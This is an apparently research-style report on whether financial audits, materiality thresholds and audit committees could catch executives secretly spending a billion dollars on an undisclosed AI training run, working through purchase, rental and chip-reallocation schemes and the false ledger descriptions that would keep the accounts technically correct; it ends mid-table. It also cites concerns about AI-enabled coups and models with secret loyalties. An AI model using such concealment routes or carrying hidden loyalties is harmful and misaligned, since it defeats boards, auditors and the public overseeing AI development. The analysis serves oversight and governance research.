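# Financial audits, materiality and audit committees as checks on hidden AI compute spending

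## What financial audits are for, and the billion-dollar training run as a test case

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. The company's managers prepare financial statements: a balance sheet of what it owns and owes, an income statement of what it earned and spent over the year, a cash flow statement, and notes that explain the figures. An outside accounting firm, the external auditor, tests those statements and publishes an opinion on them, so that shareholders and lenders need not take the managers' word. The company also has internal checks. Finance staff approve and record payments, internal auditors examine how the company runs, and the audit committee, a group of directors, oversees financial reporting.

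Nobody designed these checks with artificial intelligence in mind. The companies that build the most capable AI models can now spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and a few executives at such a company could try to put a billion of it into a model without telling the board, the investors or most of the staff. Auditors test whether the company recorded the billion dollars correctly, but they mostly don't examine what the computing was for, so a company can get every figure right while keeping the model secret.

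### What the auditor's opinion covers

In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's general standard, *AS 1000* (2024), makes managers responsible for the financial statements and the auditor responsible for an opinion on whether those statements are "presented fairly, in all material respects", under the applicable accounting rules. A misstatement is a difference between the accounts and what those rules require, whether in an amount, a classification or a disclosure. It is material if it would probably influence a reasonable investor.

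A clean opinion means the auditor has obtained "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB describes this as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. In practice, the auditor gathers evidence until the risk of approving materially wrong accounts is suitably low. Auditors of private companies, which have included several leading AI laboratories, seek the same level of assurance. *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019), a standard from the American accountants' professional body, has nearly identical wording and attributes the lack of absolute assurance to the inherent limitations of an audit.

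The duty also covers fraud, but only when it causes a material misstatement. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, call auditors gatekeepers but describe their responsibility as covering material misstatements. The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, which the current standard replaced, stated explicitly that auditors had no responsibility to plan their work to catch smaller ones. Auditors must also keep a questioning mind, and should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

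At many listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, which are the approvals, checks and separations of duty meant to ensure that the company authorises and records its spending properly. Neither opinion covers whether the company spent its money wisely or safely. If a company pays a supplier a billion dollars for chips and records the purchase at that amount, the figure is right, whatever the chips are used to compute.

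The four groups that check a company's finances are easy to confuse, partly because three of them, including the audit committee, have "audit" in their names.

| | Who they are | Whom they answer to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff | Employees | The chief financial officer | Approve, pay and record spending |
| Internal audit | Employees or contractors | The board, usually through the audit committee | Examine the company's operations and controls |
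| External auditor | An independent accounting firm | The audit committee, which hires it, and investors, who rely on its opinion | Tests the financial statements and gives an opinion |
| Audit committee | Directors | The full board and the shareholders | Oversees financial reporting and both kinds of auditor |

Each of these checks has a weakness when senior people have something to hide. Finance staff handle the invoices, but they work for the executives. The external auditor is independent of the executives, and according to the PCAOB its duty to investors goes beyond its relationship with management or the audit committee, but it sees far fewer transactions than the finance staff do. Internal auditors can ask what a building full of chips is being used for only if someone includes the question in their annual plan. The audit committee can question everyone, but its members are part-time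 directors who rely heavily on what others tell them.

### Why a training run can cost a billion dollars

Training is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests from customers or the company's own staff. Both use the same kinds of chips, and a company can often move a chip from one job to the other. The natural unit for measuring either is the chip-hour, which is one chip available or in use for one hour.

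Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning computation into dollars:

cost = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours a run needs, and the last term is the price per chip-hour, which they assume is between $1.50 and $3.00. At $2, a billion dollars pays for 500 million chip-hours, or about 208,000 chips running continuously for 100 days. Those chips would perform roughly 4.5 × 10^26 operations if they were the Nvidia model used as the standard and ran at a quarter of its peak speed.

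A billion-dollar training run would be very large, but it is plausible. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It cited Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expected developers to come close to that figure in 2024. In Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, outside estimates for the costliest known runs had reached only the hundreds of millions by July 2026, in 2023 dollars, about ten times the level of GPT-4 in 2023. Such estimates are rough and cover only models that outsiders know about. A developer that spent a billion dollars on computing would also have to pay its staff. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model in the 2024 study, according to a summary by Epoch AI, the research group behind it.

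The biggest change since 2023 is the growth in total spending on computing and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on these in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A billion-dollar training run would have cost more than twice the 2023 total, but only about a tenth of that quarter's. The quarter's spending also exceeded that of the entire first half of 2026, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts at $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion.

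Much of this spending never leads to a product, which makes it easier to hide a training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models took only about 10 percent of it. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. So it is normal for a finance officer to see heavy research spending that doesn't result in a new model.

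### Three versions of the hidden run

The fear behind the test case is that a small group could use such a model to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead. The report warns of leaders who keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, and of models with secret loyalties, which would seem to serve everybody while working for one person or faction. A training run known only to a handful of insiders would help with either plan, because nobody else could examine the model. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret from most of their staff, so doing that proves little by itself,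 but keeping a run secret from the board is harder to explain.

Suppose the insiders are one or more senior executives and the engineers who carry out the training run. The board, its audit committee, the external auditor, the investors and most employees do not know about the run. Who else the insiders have to mislead depends on where they get the computing power.

In version A the company buys new chips, and the insiders present them as routine data-centre investment. The purchase would have to cost more than the run, because chips keep working for years after a run of a few months ends. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) prices an Nvidia H100 chip at $25,000, so the 208,000 chips in the example above would cost about $5.2 billion before servers and cabling. Yet an order of that size can pass for one phase of a normal project. Epoch AI puts the up-front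 cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. The purchasing department, the finance staff and probably the board all know about the chips, so the insiders have to hide only what the chips will be used for first.

In Version B, the company rents the computing from a cloud provider instead of buying it, and its cloud bill rises by a billion dollars over the run. The insiders attribute the increase to customer demand or general research. Finance staff see the larger bill and may well ask about it, so the insiders must give them and whoever owns the budget a false or very vague reason. The cloud provider knows how many chips the company reserved and for how long, so an outside party holds one piece of the evidence.

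In version C, the company already owns or rents the chips, and the insiders move them from another use, such as serving customers or a research project they have quietly shelved. The billion dollars is a share of costs the company would have borne anyway, so the finance staff see no new invoice or expense. The insiders' difficulty is instead with the engineers who schedule work on the chips and the teams left with fewer chips.

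The three versions also land in different places in the accounts, as an asset, as an expense, or as no new entry at all.

### The claim that money leaves a trace

Researchers in compute governance, the study of how to regulate AI through the chips it needs, have often argued that training on this scale is hard to hide. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the financial argument most directly. Rahman imagines a developer who evades regulation by spreading chips across many sites, each too small to require registration. Satellites and power meters might miss the sites, but the spending is harder to disguise. The hardware would cost about $441 million to match Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large 2024 model, and $3.8 billion to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 law on frontier developers. Rahman writes that buying on this scale is "easily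 detectable when done by private entities in market economies", and compares detecting it to the way banks and police catch people who split up cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

Others had reached a similar view. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, sorts the obstacles to regulation by depth and calls unsanctioned training "shallow", partly because few data centres could do the work and partly because the capital expenditure is so large. Some of that assessment is now out of date. *Certified Safe* relied on an executive order that made operators of large clusters report to the US government, and the order lapsed in January 2025. The paper also dates from a time when the most expensive models cost a little over $100 million. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to spot covert projects that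 are renting chips or hiring researchers.

Nearly all of this work assumes an outside investigator. Rahman's is a "governing body" that could audit suspicious organisations. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a Verifier that checks a Prover, which may be a whole country. To an outside investigator, a billion dollars of chips is a strong signal, because most organisations have no reason to buy them. An AI company's own auditors have much better access than any outsider, since they can see its ledgers, contracts and invoices, but the company buys chips every month, so a purchase that would reveal a covert project elsewhere is routine there. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting AI systems that escape control, argues that procurement and budget records, which analysts have used for decades to uncover fraud, could also be used for AI safety.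 It concedes the same difficulty, that some of the flows are legitimate institutional spending.

Rahman's argument also depends on the training run being spread across hundreds of sites, which would require hundreds of leases and a large workforce, any member of which might reveal it. The paper acknowledges that a small team inside one secure facility could in principle carry out a centralised run. A frontier company already has such facilities, and in version C it would not have to buy anything.

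*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety audits, which are distinct from financial audits, and describes four levels of scrutiny for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the two lower levels to miss undisclosed training runs, even with months of work and interviews across the company. Auditors at the third level could find major ones, "given adequate compute accounting", but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that level was not yet feasible and might become so in early 2027 if investment began soon. They also suggest a warning sign that does not require finding the run itself. A company that cannot account for all of its computing may not understand what it is doing, or may be misleading its auditors. Financial auditors look for similar unexplained gaps in cash and inventory, but checking for a hidden run this way would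 require records of chip-hours and their uses, and a company can produce accurate financial statements without showing anyone such records.

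## How computing costs are recorded in a company's accounts

Accountants classify spending by what a company bought and how quickly the company uses it up. Chips last for years, so a company records their cost as an asset on its balance sheet and moves it to the income statement in instalments. A month of cloud computing is used up by the end of the month, so the company records it as an expense straight away. US companies follow the Financial Accounting Standards Board's Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), which is divided into numbered topics. Three topics cover most of the accounting for a training run's cost: ASC 360 on property and equipment, ASC 842 on leases, and ASC 730 on research and development. None of the three requires a company to disclose which model it trained.

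### Buying the chips

Suppose the order in version A is for a $5 billion cluster. Signing it normally changes nothing on the balance sheet, because the supplier has delivered nothing and the company doesn't yet owe the price. If the company pays a deposit, its cash falls and it records the deposit as another asset. As the racks arrive, accountants record their cost in an account called construction in progress, along with freight, installation and some of the interest on any loan that funds the project. When the cluster is ready for use, they move the total into computer equipment, and depreciation begins.

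The usual method spreads the cost evenly:

annual depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

The $5 billion cluster costs $1 billion a year in depreciation, or about $83 million a month, if it has a useful life of five years and no resale value. Management estimates the useful life, and an estimate of six years would lower the annual charge to $833 million.

Under this kind of depreciation, the company records the same $83 million expense each month whether the chips serve customers, train a secret model or stand idle. A secret run that fills the cluster for a year therefore uses a billion dollars of computing without producing a new invoice from the chip supplier, which sent its last one when the chips arrived. Electricity is a partial exception. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, so the power bill would rise if the cluster would otherwise have been idle.

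A company that owns its chips can also record a much smaller expense for the same run. Renting the 208,000 chips in the earlier example for 100 days costs a billion dollars. If the company instead bought them for $5.2 billion and spread that cost evenly over five years, it would record about $285 million of depreciation for the 100 days. Servers, buildings and power would add to the owner's expense, but the rental price also has to cover the provider's financing, idle time and profit.

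ASC 730 requires companies to record research and development costs as expenses when they arise, because the benefits are too uncertain to count as an asset. It makes an exception for equipment with an alternative future use, whether in another research project or elsewhere in the business. The company records such equipment as an asset, and only its depreciation counts as research expense while it is used for research. The board could hardly overlook an immediate $5 billion expense for chips the insiders bought for a research project, but the company would have to record one only if the chips were useless outside that project.

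AI chips easily pass this test because the company can use them to train another model or serve customers after the secret run ends. An honest accountant who knew everything about the run would still record the $5 billion as capital expenditure. The balance sheet is therefore correct even if insiders misled their colleagues about the purpose of the purchase by calling it a data-centre expansion.

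Nor does the finished model give the run away. Its training costs were research expenses, so the model usually has no line of its own on the balance sheet, and an auditor who works down the list of assets will not come to it. (Separate rules for software can require a company to capitalise some development costs once completion is probable, so there may be exceptions.)

The insiders could still cause an error in version A through timing. Engineers test a new cluster before they hand it over, and until then the company records it as construction in progress and doesn't depreciate it. If the insiders ran the secret job for 100 days while claiming to test the cluster, the company would start depreciation late and understate its expenses by about $274 million. That would be a misstatement, but an auditor who found it might correct the start date without learning what the chips had been doing.

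### Renting the computing

When a company rents computing capacity, the accounting depends on whether the contract is a lease or a service. Under ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls identified equipment for a period of time, which means getting substantially all the economic benefit from the equipment and deciding how to use it. A company that rents a particular hall of servers for five years and chooses what they run has a lease, whereas one that buys processing from whichever machines the provider assigns has a service contract, even if the number of chips is the same.

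When a company buys computing as a service, it records an expense as it receives the computing. When it leases the equipment, it records a debt and a matching asset on the day the equipment becomes available. The debt is the present value of the fixed payments it owes, and the asset is the right to use the equipment. The company then spreads the cost over the term of the lease. Companies may keep leases of twelve months or less off the balance sheet, so a 100-day rental would normally appear only as an expense.

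Anthropic has used both kinds of contract. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, write that until recently Anthropic bought mostly cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now moving towards leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a separate company buys the racks of chips for such leases, and Anthropic leases them for five years.

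Anthropic buys very little outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. None of these were on its balance sheet, because a lease is recorded there only when it starts. A $5 billion purchase of chips would have been about ten times the company's half-year spending on equipment, so version A would stand out more at Anthropic than at a company that builds its own data centres. The spending would be easier to hide in a lease, since the Broadcom leases alone average about $1 billion every eleven days.

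If the company buys a billion dollars of credits from a cloud provider in advance, it records the payment as an asset called a prepaid expense. As engineers use the credits, accountants move the cost from that asset to the income statement. The company may have made the payment in an earlier quarter, under an approval unrelated to the secret run. In that case, an investigator who looked only at payments made during the run would not find it.

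Under a fixed-payment commitment, a company owes the money whether or not it uses the computing. Until the provider makes the capacity available, the commitment normally appears only in the notes to the accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion promised to Google's cloud business. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or comes from contracts that can still be terminated. It also reports that the company expects to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1 billion every five days.

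Such commitments can leave a company with computing capacity that it must pay for but doesn't need. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand fell short, the company would still owe the same amount, and a secret run on the unused machines would not add to it.

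An insider who needed extra capacity at short notice would also have a ready explanation for the expense. Anthropic's computing expense rose by about $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter. The company told investors that it had used $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A hidden billion-dollar rental would have been less than a quarter of the $4.3 billion increase.

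However, the supplier also records the sale in its own accounts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's $5 billion with the $5.028 billion of revenue that SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic, recorded from an unnamed "Customer B" in the same quarter. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. Neither company's filing links the two figures, and some of the short-term computing might have come from other suppliers. Even a confirmed match would show only that Anthropic bought the computing, not what Anthropic did with it.

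### Moving chips, and the split between research and customers

In version C, where the insiders move chips the company already has, the total cost stays the same but may belong under a different heading.

Many companies divide their expenses by function. Cost of revenue is what it costs to deliver the product, which for an AI company includes inference for paying customers. Research and development includes training, experiments and the researchers' pay. Because chips move between the two, accountants need a way to share out their cost. A common approach is to use records of chip-hours:

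research share of cost = total computing cost × (research chip-hours ÷ all chip-hours used)

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion on computing, 30 percent of it to serve customers and 70 percent for research. Insiders then move a tenth of all the chip-hours from serving customers to a secret run. If the usage records are accurate, cost of revenue falls from $3 billion to $2 billion and research expense rises from $7 billion to $8 billion. If the insiders leave the chips tagged as serving customers, the accounts still show $3 billion and $7 billion, so each line is wrong by $1 billion even though the total is right.

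Suppose they take the chips from a research project that they have quietly shelved. The cost still belongs in research. Every figure in the financial statements is correct, and so is the split between research and other costs, but the project named in the internal records no longer exists.

The accounting entries look much the same whether or not insiders lie about the spending. Each entry has a debit, which adds to an asset or an expense, and an equal credit, which adds to a debt or reduces an asset. In the table below, the insiders change only the description.

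| Event | Entry, in millions of dollars | Honest description | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the chips arrive | Debit construction in progress 5,000; credit accounts payable 5,000 | Cluster for an unannounced model | Data-centre expansion |
| A: the run fills the cluster for a year | Debit research expense 1,000; credit accumulated depreciation 1,000 | Depreciation, unannounced model | Depreciation, general research |
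| B: the cloud bill arrives | Debit research expense 1,000; credit accounts payable 1,000 | Cloud computing, unannounced model | Cloud computing, experiments |
| C: chips move from a shelved project | No new entry; 1,000 stays in research expense | Unannounced model | The shelved project |

A company's published accounts show totals from its ledger, without the descriptions of individual entries. A false description therefore doesn't make the totals wrong, though it may still be unlawful under the books-and-records rule for public companies.

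### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a planned stock-market listing, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's accounts. It reports $8.945 billion in "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of 2026 as a single line. EconoTimes puts the figure for the first half of 2025 at $2.334 billion. These interim figures are unaudited, as Rijo notes, but the filing also contains audited annual accounts.

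The line covers training and inference together. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing does split the half-year's bill. Most went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. But research includes much more than training, as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, so the split does not show how much was spent on training, let alone on any one model. If "most" means more than half, research took at least $4.5 billion in those six months, which is more than enough to include a hidden billion-dollar run.

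Outsiders cannot check the split against physical quantities either. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not report how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, how much is in use, or how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) it handled for customers. They want these figures so that investors can judge whether the computing will earn a return. The figures would also help outsiders estimate how much computing was left for other purposes.

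OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 became public by another route. The journalist Ed Zitron saw the financial documents and published the main lines, as Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, describes. Zitron shared them with the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Later accounts of OpenAI's costs repeat the same numbers, so they are not independent confirmation. In billions of dollars, Zitron's figures are:

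| OpenAI's expense line | 2024 | 2025 | Charged by Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

OpenAI divides its expenses by function, while Anthropic's headline expense line groups costs by what the company bought. Neither OpenAI's research line nor Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line measures training costs alone, because OpenAI's includes staff and other non-computing costs and Anthropic's includes inference for customers.

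The Microsoft column is closer to a computing bill, since Microsoft is OpenAI's largest cloud supplier. Zitron believes that the $10.59 billion under research "most likely refers to the cost of training OpenAI's models". TechSpot similarly guesses that the research line is largely training and that the growth in cost of revenue is inference. Neither reading comes from OpenAI's statements, and treating research spending as mostly training is probably too simple. If Denain and Wu's 10 percent share for final training runs still held in 2025, and if the whole $10.59 billion was for computing, the final runs of released models cost about a billion dollars in total. A secret billion-dollar run could then have cost as much as all the acknowledged final runs combined and still made up only about 5 percent of the whole research line.

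That line also grew by $11.4 billion in a year, so an extra billion would be hard to notice from the total alone. The accounts can also record computing costs before the company pays them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, so part of that year's cost was recorded but unpaid. Someone tracking bank payments would therefore place the same computing in a different month from someone tracking expenses.

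### Which false story makes the accounts wrong

In version B, the insiders can attribute the larger cloud bill to either general research or customer demand. If they blame general research, accountants still record the cost in the correct category. If they blame customer demand, accountants wrongly charge it to cost of revenue. This misstates the gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, which investors watch closely.

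In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, for a gross margin of about 43 percent. Falsely recording $1 billion of research computing as cost of revenue would cut that margin to 35 percent without changing the net loss. At a company that reports computing as one line, as Anthropic does, the same false entry would leave that line unchanged and distort only the split between computing for research and computing for customers.

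Insiders can hide the purpose of a training run by lying only about which research project the computing was for, while the accountants apply the rules correctly. They don't need to record the cloud bill as equipment, which would do more damage to the accounts. The company would then show an asset it did not have and overstate its profit, as the telephone company WorldCom did when it recorded network charges as capital expenditure.

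The table shows a hypothetical run that uses a billion dollars of computing at a company that reports its expenses by function. Version C has two rows because the result depends on where the chips came from.

| Version | Correct record | False story that leaves the accounts right | False story that causes a misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: buys chips | $5 billion asset, then $1 billion of research depreciation for the year of the run | "Data-centre expansion", then "general research" | "Serving customers": $1 billion in cost of revenue that belongs in research. "Still testing": depreciation starts late |
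| B: rents computing | $1 billion of research expense, plus an asset and a debt if the contract is a lease of more than a year | "General research" | "Customer demand": $1 billion in the wrong line. "New equipment": assets and profit too high by up to $1 billion |
| C: takes chips from a research project | No change; the $1 billion stays in research | "The old project is still running" | None needed, and none results unless someone moves the cost to another line |
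| C: takes chips from customer service | $1 billion moves from cost of revenue to research | "General research" | "Still serving customers": cost of revenue $1 billion too high and research $1 billion too low |

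## Materiality: how big an error must be to matter

If someone uses a false story to get a billion dollars recorded on the wrong line of the accounts, the external auditor has to decide whether the error is big enough to matter. Every large company's accounts contain some errors, and auditors can't track down all of them. So the auditor sets a dollar threshold before testing anything, plans the audit around it, and uses it at the end to judge the errors found. A billion dollars is many times the likely threshold at some AI companies and a small fraction of it at others.

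### The reasonable investor

The American definition of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), since renumbered AS 2105, quotes this test and adds no definition of its own. Auditors must plan their work to detect errors that would be material alone or when added together.

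Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 320, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010). It treats an error as material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions people make from the accounts. US rules for auditing private companies once used nearly the same words. Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?*, an accounting firm's guide from 2019, reports that a task force had recommended the PCAOB's wording instead because it was closest to the Supreme Court's, and the profession has since adopted it. These differences in wording hardly matter for an error of a billion dollars.

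Auditors judge whether an error is material by what readers of the accounts need. Under ISA 320, they may assume that readers understand business and accounting, and know that the accounts are accurate only down to some threshold. Auditors consider the needs of such readers as a group and leave aside the special needs of particular individuals. They would therefore not set materiality to suit a regulator searching the accounts for signs of a secret model.

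### From a benchmark to a dollar figure

The auditor starts with a benchmark, which is a figure from the accounts that readers care about, and takes a percentage of it:

overall materiality = benchmark × percentage

For a company with steady profits, auditors usually use profit before tax as the benchmark and set materiality at 5 percent of it. When profits are absent or erratic, they often use 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue, a lower rate because revenue is normally much larger than profit. The IAASB gives 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body as examples, but leaves the choice to the auditor's judgement. CPA Ireland, a professional body, advises picking a lower percentage when the risk of error is high, and notes that some auditors average three or four benchmarks.

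The auditor then sets a lower working figure, called performance materiality in the international standard and tolerable misstatement in the American one. This leaves a margin for small errors that add up to a material one and for errors the auditor may not find. The big audit firms' manuals set the figure at 50 to 90 percent of overall materiality, according to research summarised in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019).

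The lowest threshold is for errors that are "clearly trivial". Patron Accounting (2026), an Indian firm whose online calculator follows India's version of ISA 320, lists it as the last of three tiers. The auditor keeps a list of errors to weigh together at the end and leaves out any below this threshold.

For example, Zitron reports that OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025. If the auditor sets overall materiality at 1 percent of revenue, it is about $131 million. Performance materiality set at 75 percent of that is about $98 million. If the auditor treats anything under 5 percent of overall materiality as trivial, an error has to reach about $6.5 million to go on the auditor's list of misstatements.

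Auditors can also set a lower threshold for a particular account if smaller errors there would sway investors. ISA 320 gives the example of research and development costs at a pharmaceutical company. Computing costs at an AI company seem just as good a candidate, since investors watch them closely. In a group with several business units, the PCAOB requires auditors to set a working figure for each unit below the threshold for the whole group. An auditor of Alphabet who tested its AI laboratory as a separate unit would therefore use a smaller figure there, though how much smaller is again a matter of judgement.

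### Estimates for seven companies

Auditors in the United States don't publish their thresholds, so the figures in the table are estimates from the usual percentages. Anthropic's 2025 revenue, nearly $4.6 billion, comes from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on a draft of the company's prospectus. The profits of Microsoft and Amazon, from Fortune (2026), are net income, which is profit after tax, so thresholds based on pre-tax profit would be somewhat higher.

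Alphabet and Meta each earn well over $20 billion a year before tax, so a billion dollars is less than 5 percent of either company's pretax income. SpaceX's annual revenue is well below $100 billion, so a billion dollars is more than 1 percent of it.

| Company | Benchmark | Percentage | Estimated threshold | $1 billion compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Revenue, $4.6 billion | 0.5 to 1 | $23 million to $46 million | 22 to 43 times as large |
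| OpenAI, 2025 | Revenue, $13.07 billion | 0.5 to 1 | $65 million to $131 million | 8 to 15 times as large |
| SpaceX | Revenue, under $100 billion | 0.5 to 1 | Under $1 billion | Larger |
| Meta | Pre-tax profit, over $20 billion | 5 | Over $1 billion | Smaller |
| Alphabet | Pre-tax profit, over $20 billion | 5 | Over $1 billion | Smaller |
| Amazon, latest full year | Net income, $77.7 billion | 5 | $3.9 billion | About a quarter |
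| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Net income, $133.7 billion | 5 | $6.7 billion | About a seventh |

At a company with a pre-tax profit of $150 billion, 5 percent is $7.5 billion, or 57 times the OpenAI estimate of $131 million. A billion-dollar error would be immaterial there on size alone, though OpenAI's auditor could hardly accept one.

Even a large profit can be an unreliable benchmark. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from the rising value of its investment in Anthropic. Including this income in the benchmark would raise Amazon's materiality threshold by about $2.7 billion, even though the income did not come from Amazon's operations. When something exceptional raises or lowers a year's profit, ISA 320 allows the auditor to use a more normal figure based on past results.

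### Why Anthropic's net loss is a poor benchmark

Anthropic's rising value also changed its own accounts, but by adding to its losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the shares become more valuable, so does the right to receive them, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to the rising stock and adds that the notes had in effect already become shares.

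An auditor who used this $80.7 billion loss as the benchmark would tolerate larger errors in the computing bill because investors had come to value the company more highly. Five percent of the loss is about $4 billion, so a $1 billion error would look minor, even though the company's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion.

The operating loss excludes the notes, but using it makes the threshold too low. The loss was $693 million for the half-year, and 5 percent of that is only $35 million. As a company nears break-even, a threshold based on its operating result shrinks towards zero, and the auditor would have to treat almost any error as material. For companies with volatile profits, the IAASB suggests using gross profit or revenue instead.

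Whether a billion-dollar error counts as material can depend on the choice of benchmark. The next table applies four benchmarks to the 2025 accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI, using the figures from Dina and Zitron.

| Benchmark, 2025 | Anthropic | Threshold | OpenAI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | $4.6 billion | $46 million | $13.07 billion | $131 million |
| 1% of operating expenses | $12.65 billion | $127 million | $34 billion | $340 million |
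| 5% of operating loss | $8.06 billion | $403 million | $20.92 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 5% of net loss | $42 billion | $2.1 billion | $60.35 billion | $3.0 billion |

OpenAI's net loss has the same flaw as Anthropic's. The $60.35 billion loss, measured before OpenAI assigns part of it to other investors, includes $41.55 billion from changes in the value of financing instruments. Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's thresholds based on revenue, expenses and net loss average about $760 million, and nearly all of that comes from the net loss.

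Revenue is the most sensible basis for the threshold at both companies, and the auditors probably use it or something close to it. But Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast that any threshold based on it is soon out of date. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than in the entire first half. For the first nine months of the year, 1 percent of revenue is about $331 million, seven times the figure for all of 2025. Auditors who set a threshold from early estimates have to revisit it if the actual figures turn out very different. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in $67 billion a year. If annual revenue reached $100 billion, a billion-dollar error would no longer exceed 1 percent of it.

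### When a smaller error is still material

In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, the SEC's staff accept 5 percent as a starting point for judging whether an error is material, but they write that relying on it alone has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin opens with a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4 percent. The managers and the auditor conclude that this is acceptable because it is under 5 percent, and the staff reject that reasoning.

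SAB 99 sets out the views of SEC staff and is not a formal rule, though companies and auditors take it seriously. It covers accounts filed with the SEC. These now include the accounts of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which has also listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). O'Reilly's *AU-C 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit*, a practitioners' guide, suggests that auditors of private companies consider the same bulletin.

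The staff list nine circumstances that can make a small error material. They also warn against assuming that small deliberate errors don't matter. The right-hand column applies each circumstance to an accounting error arising from a hidden training run.

| Circumstance | Would it apply to a hidden run? |
|---|---|
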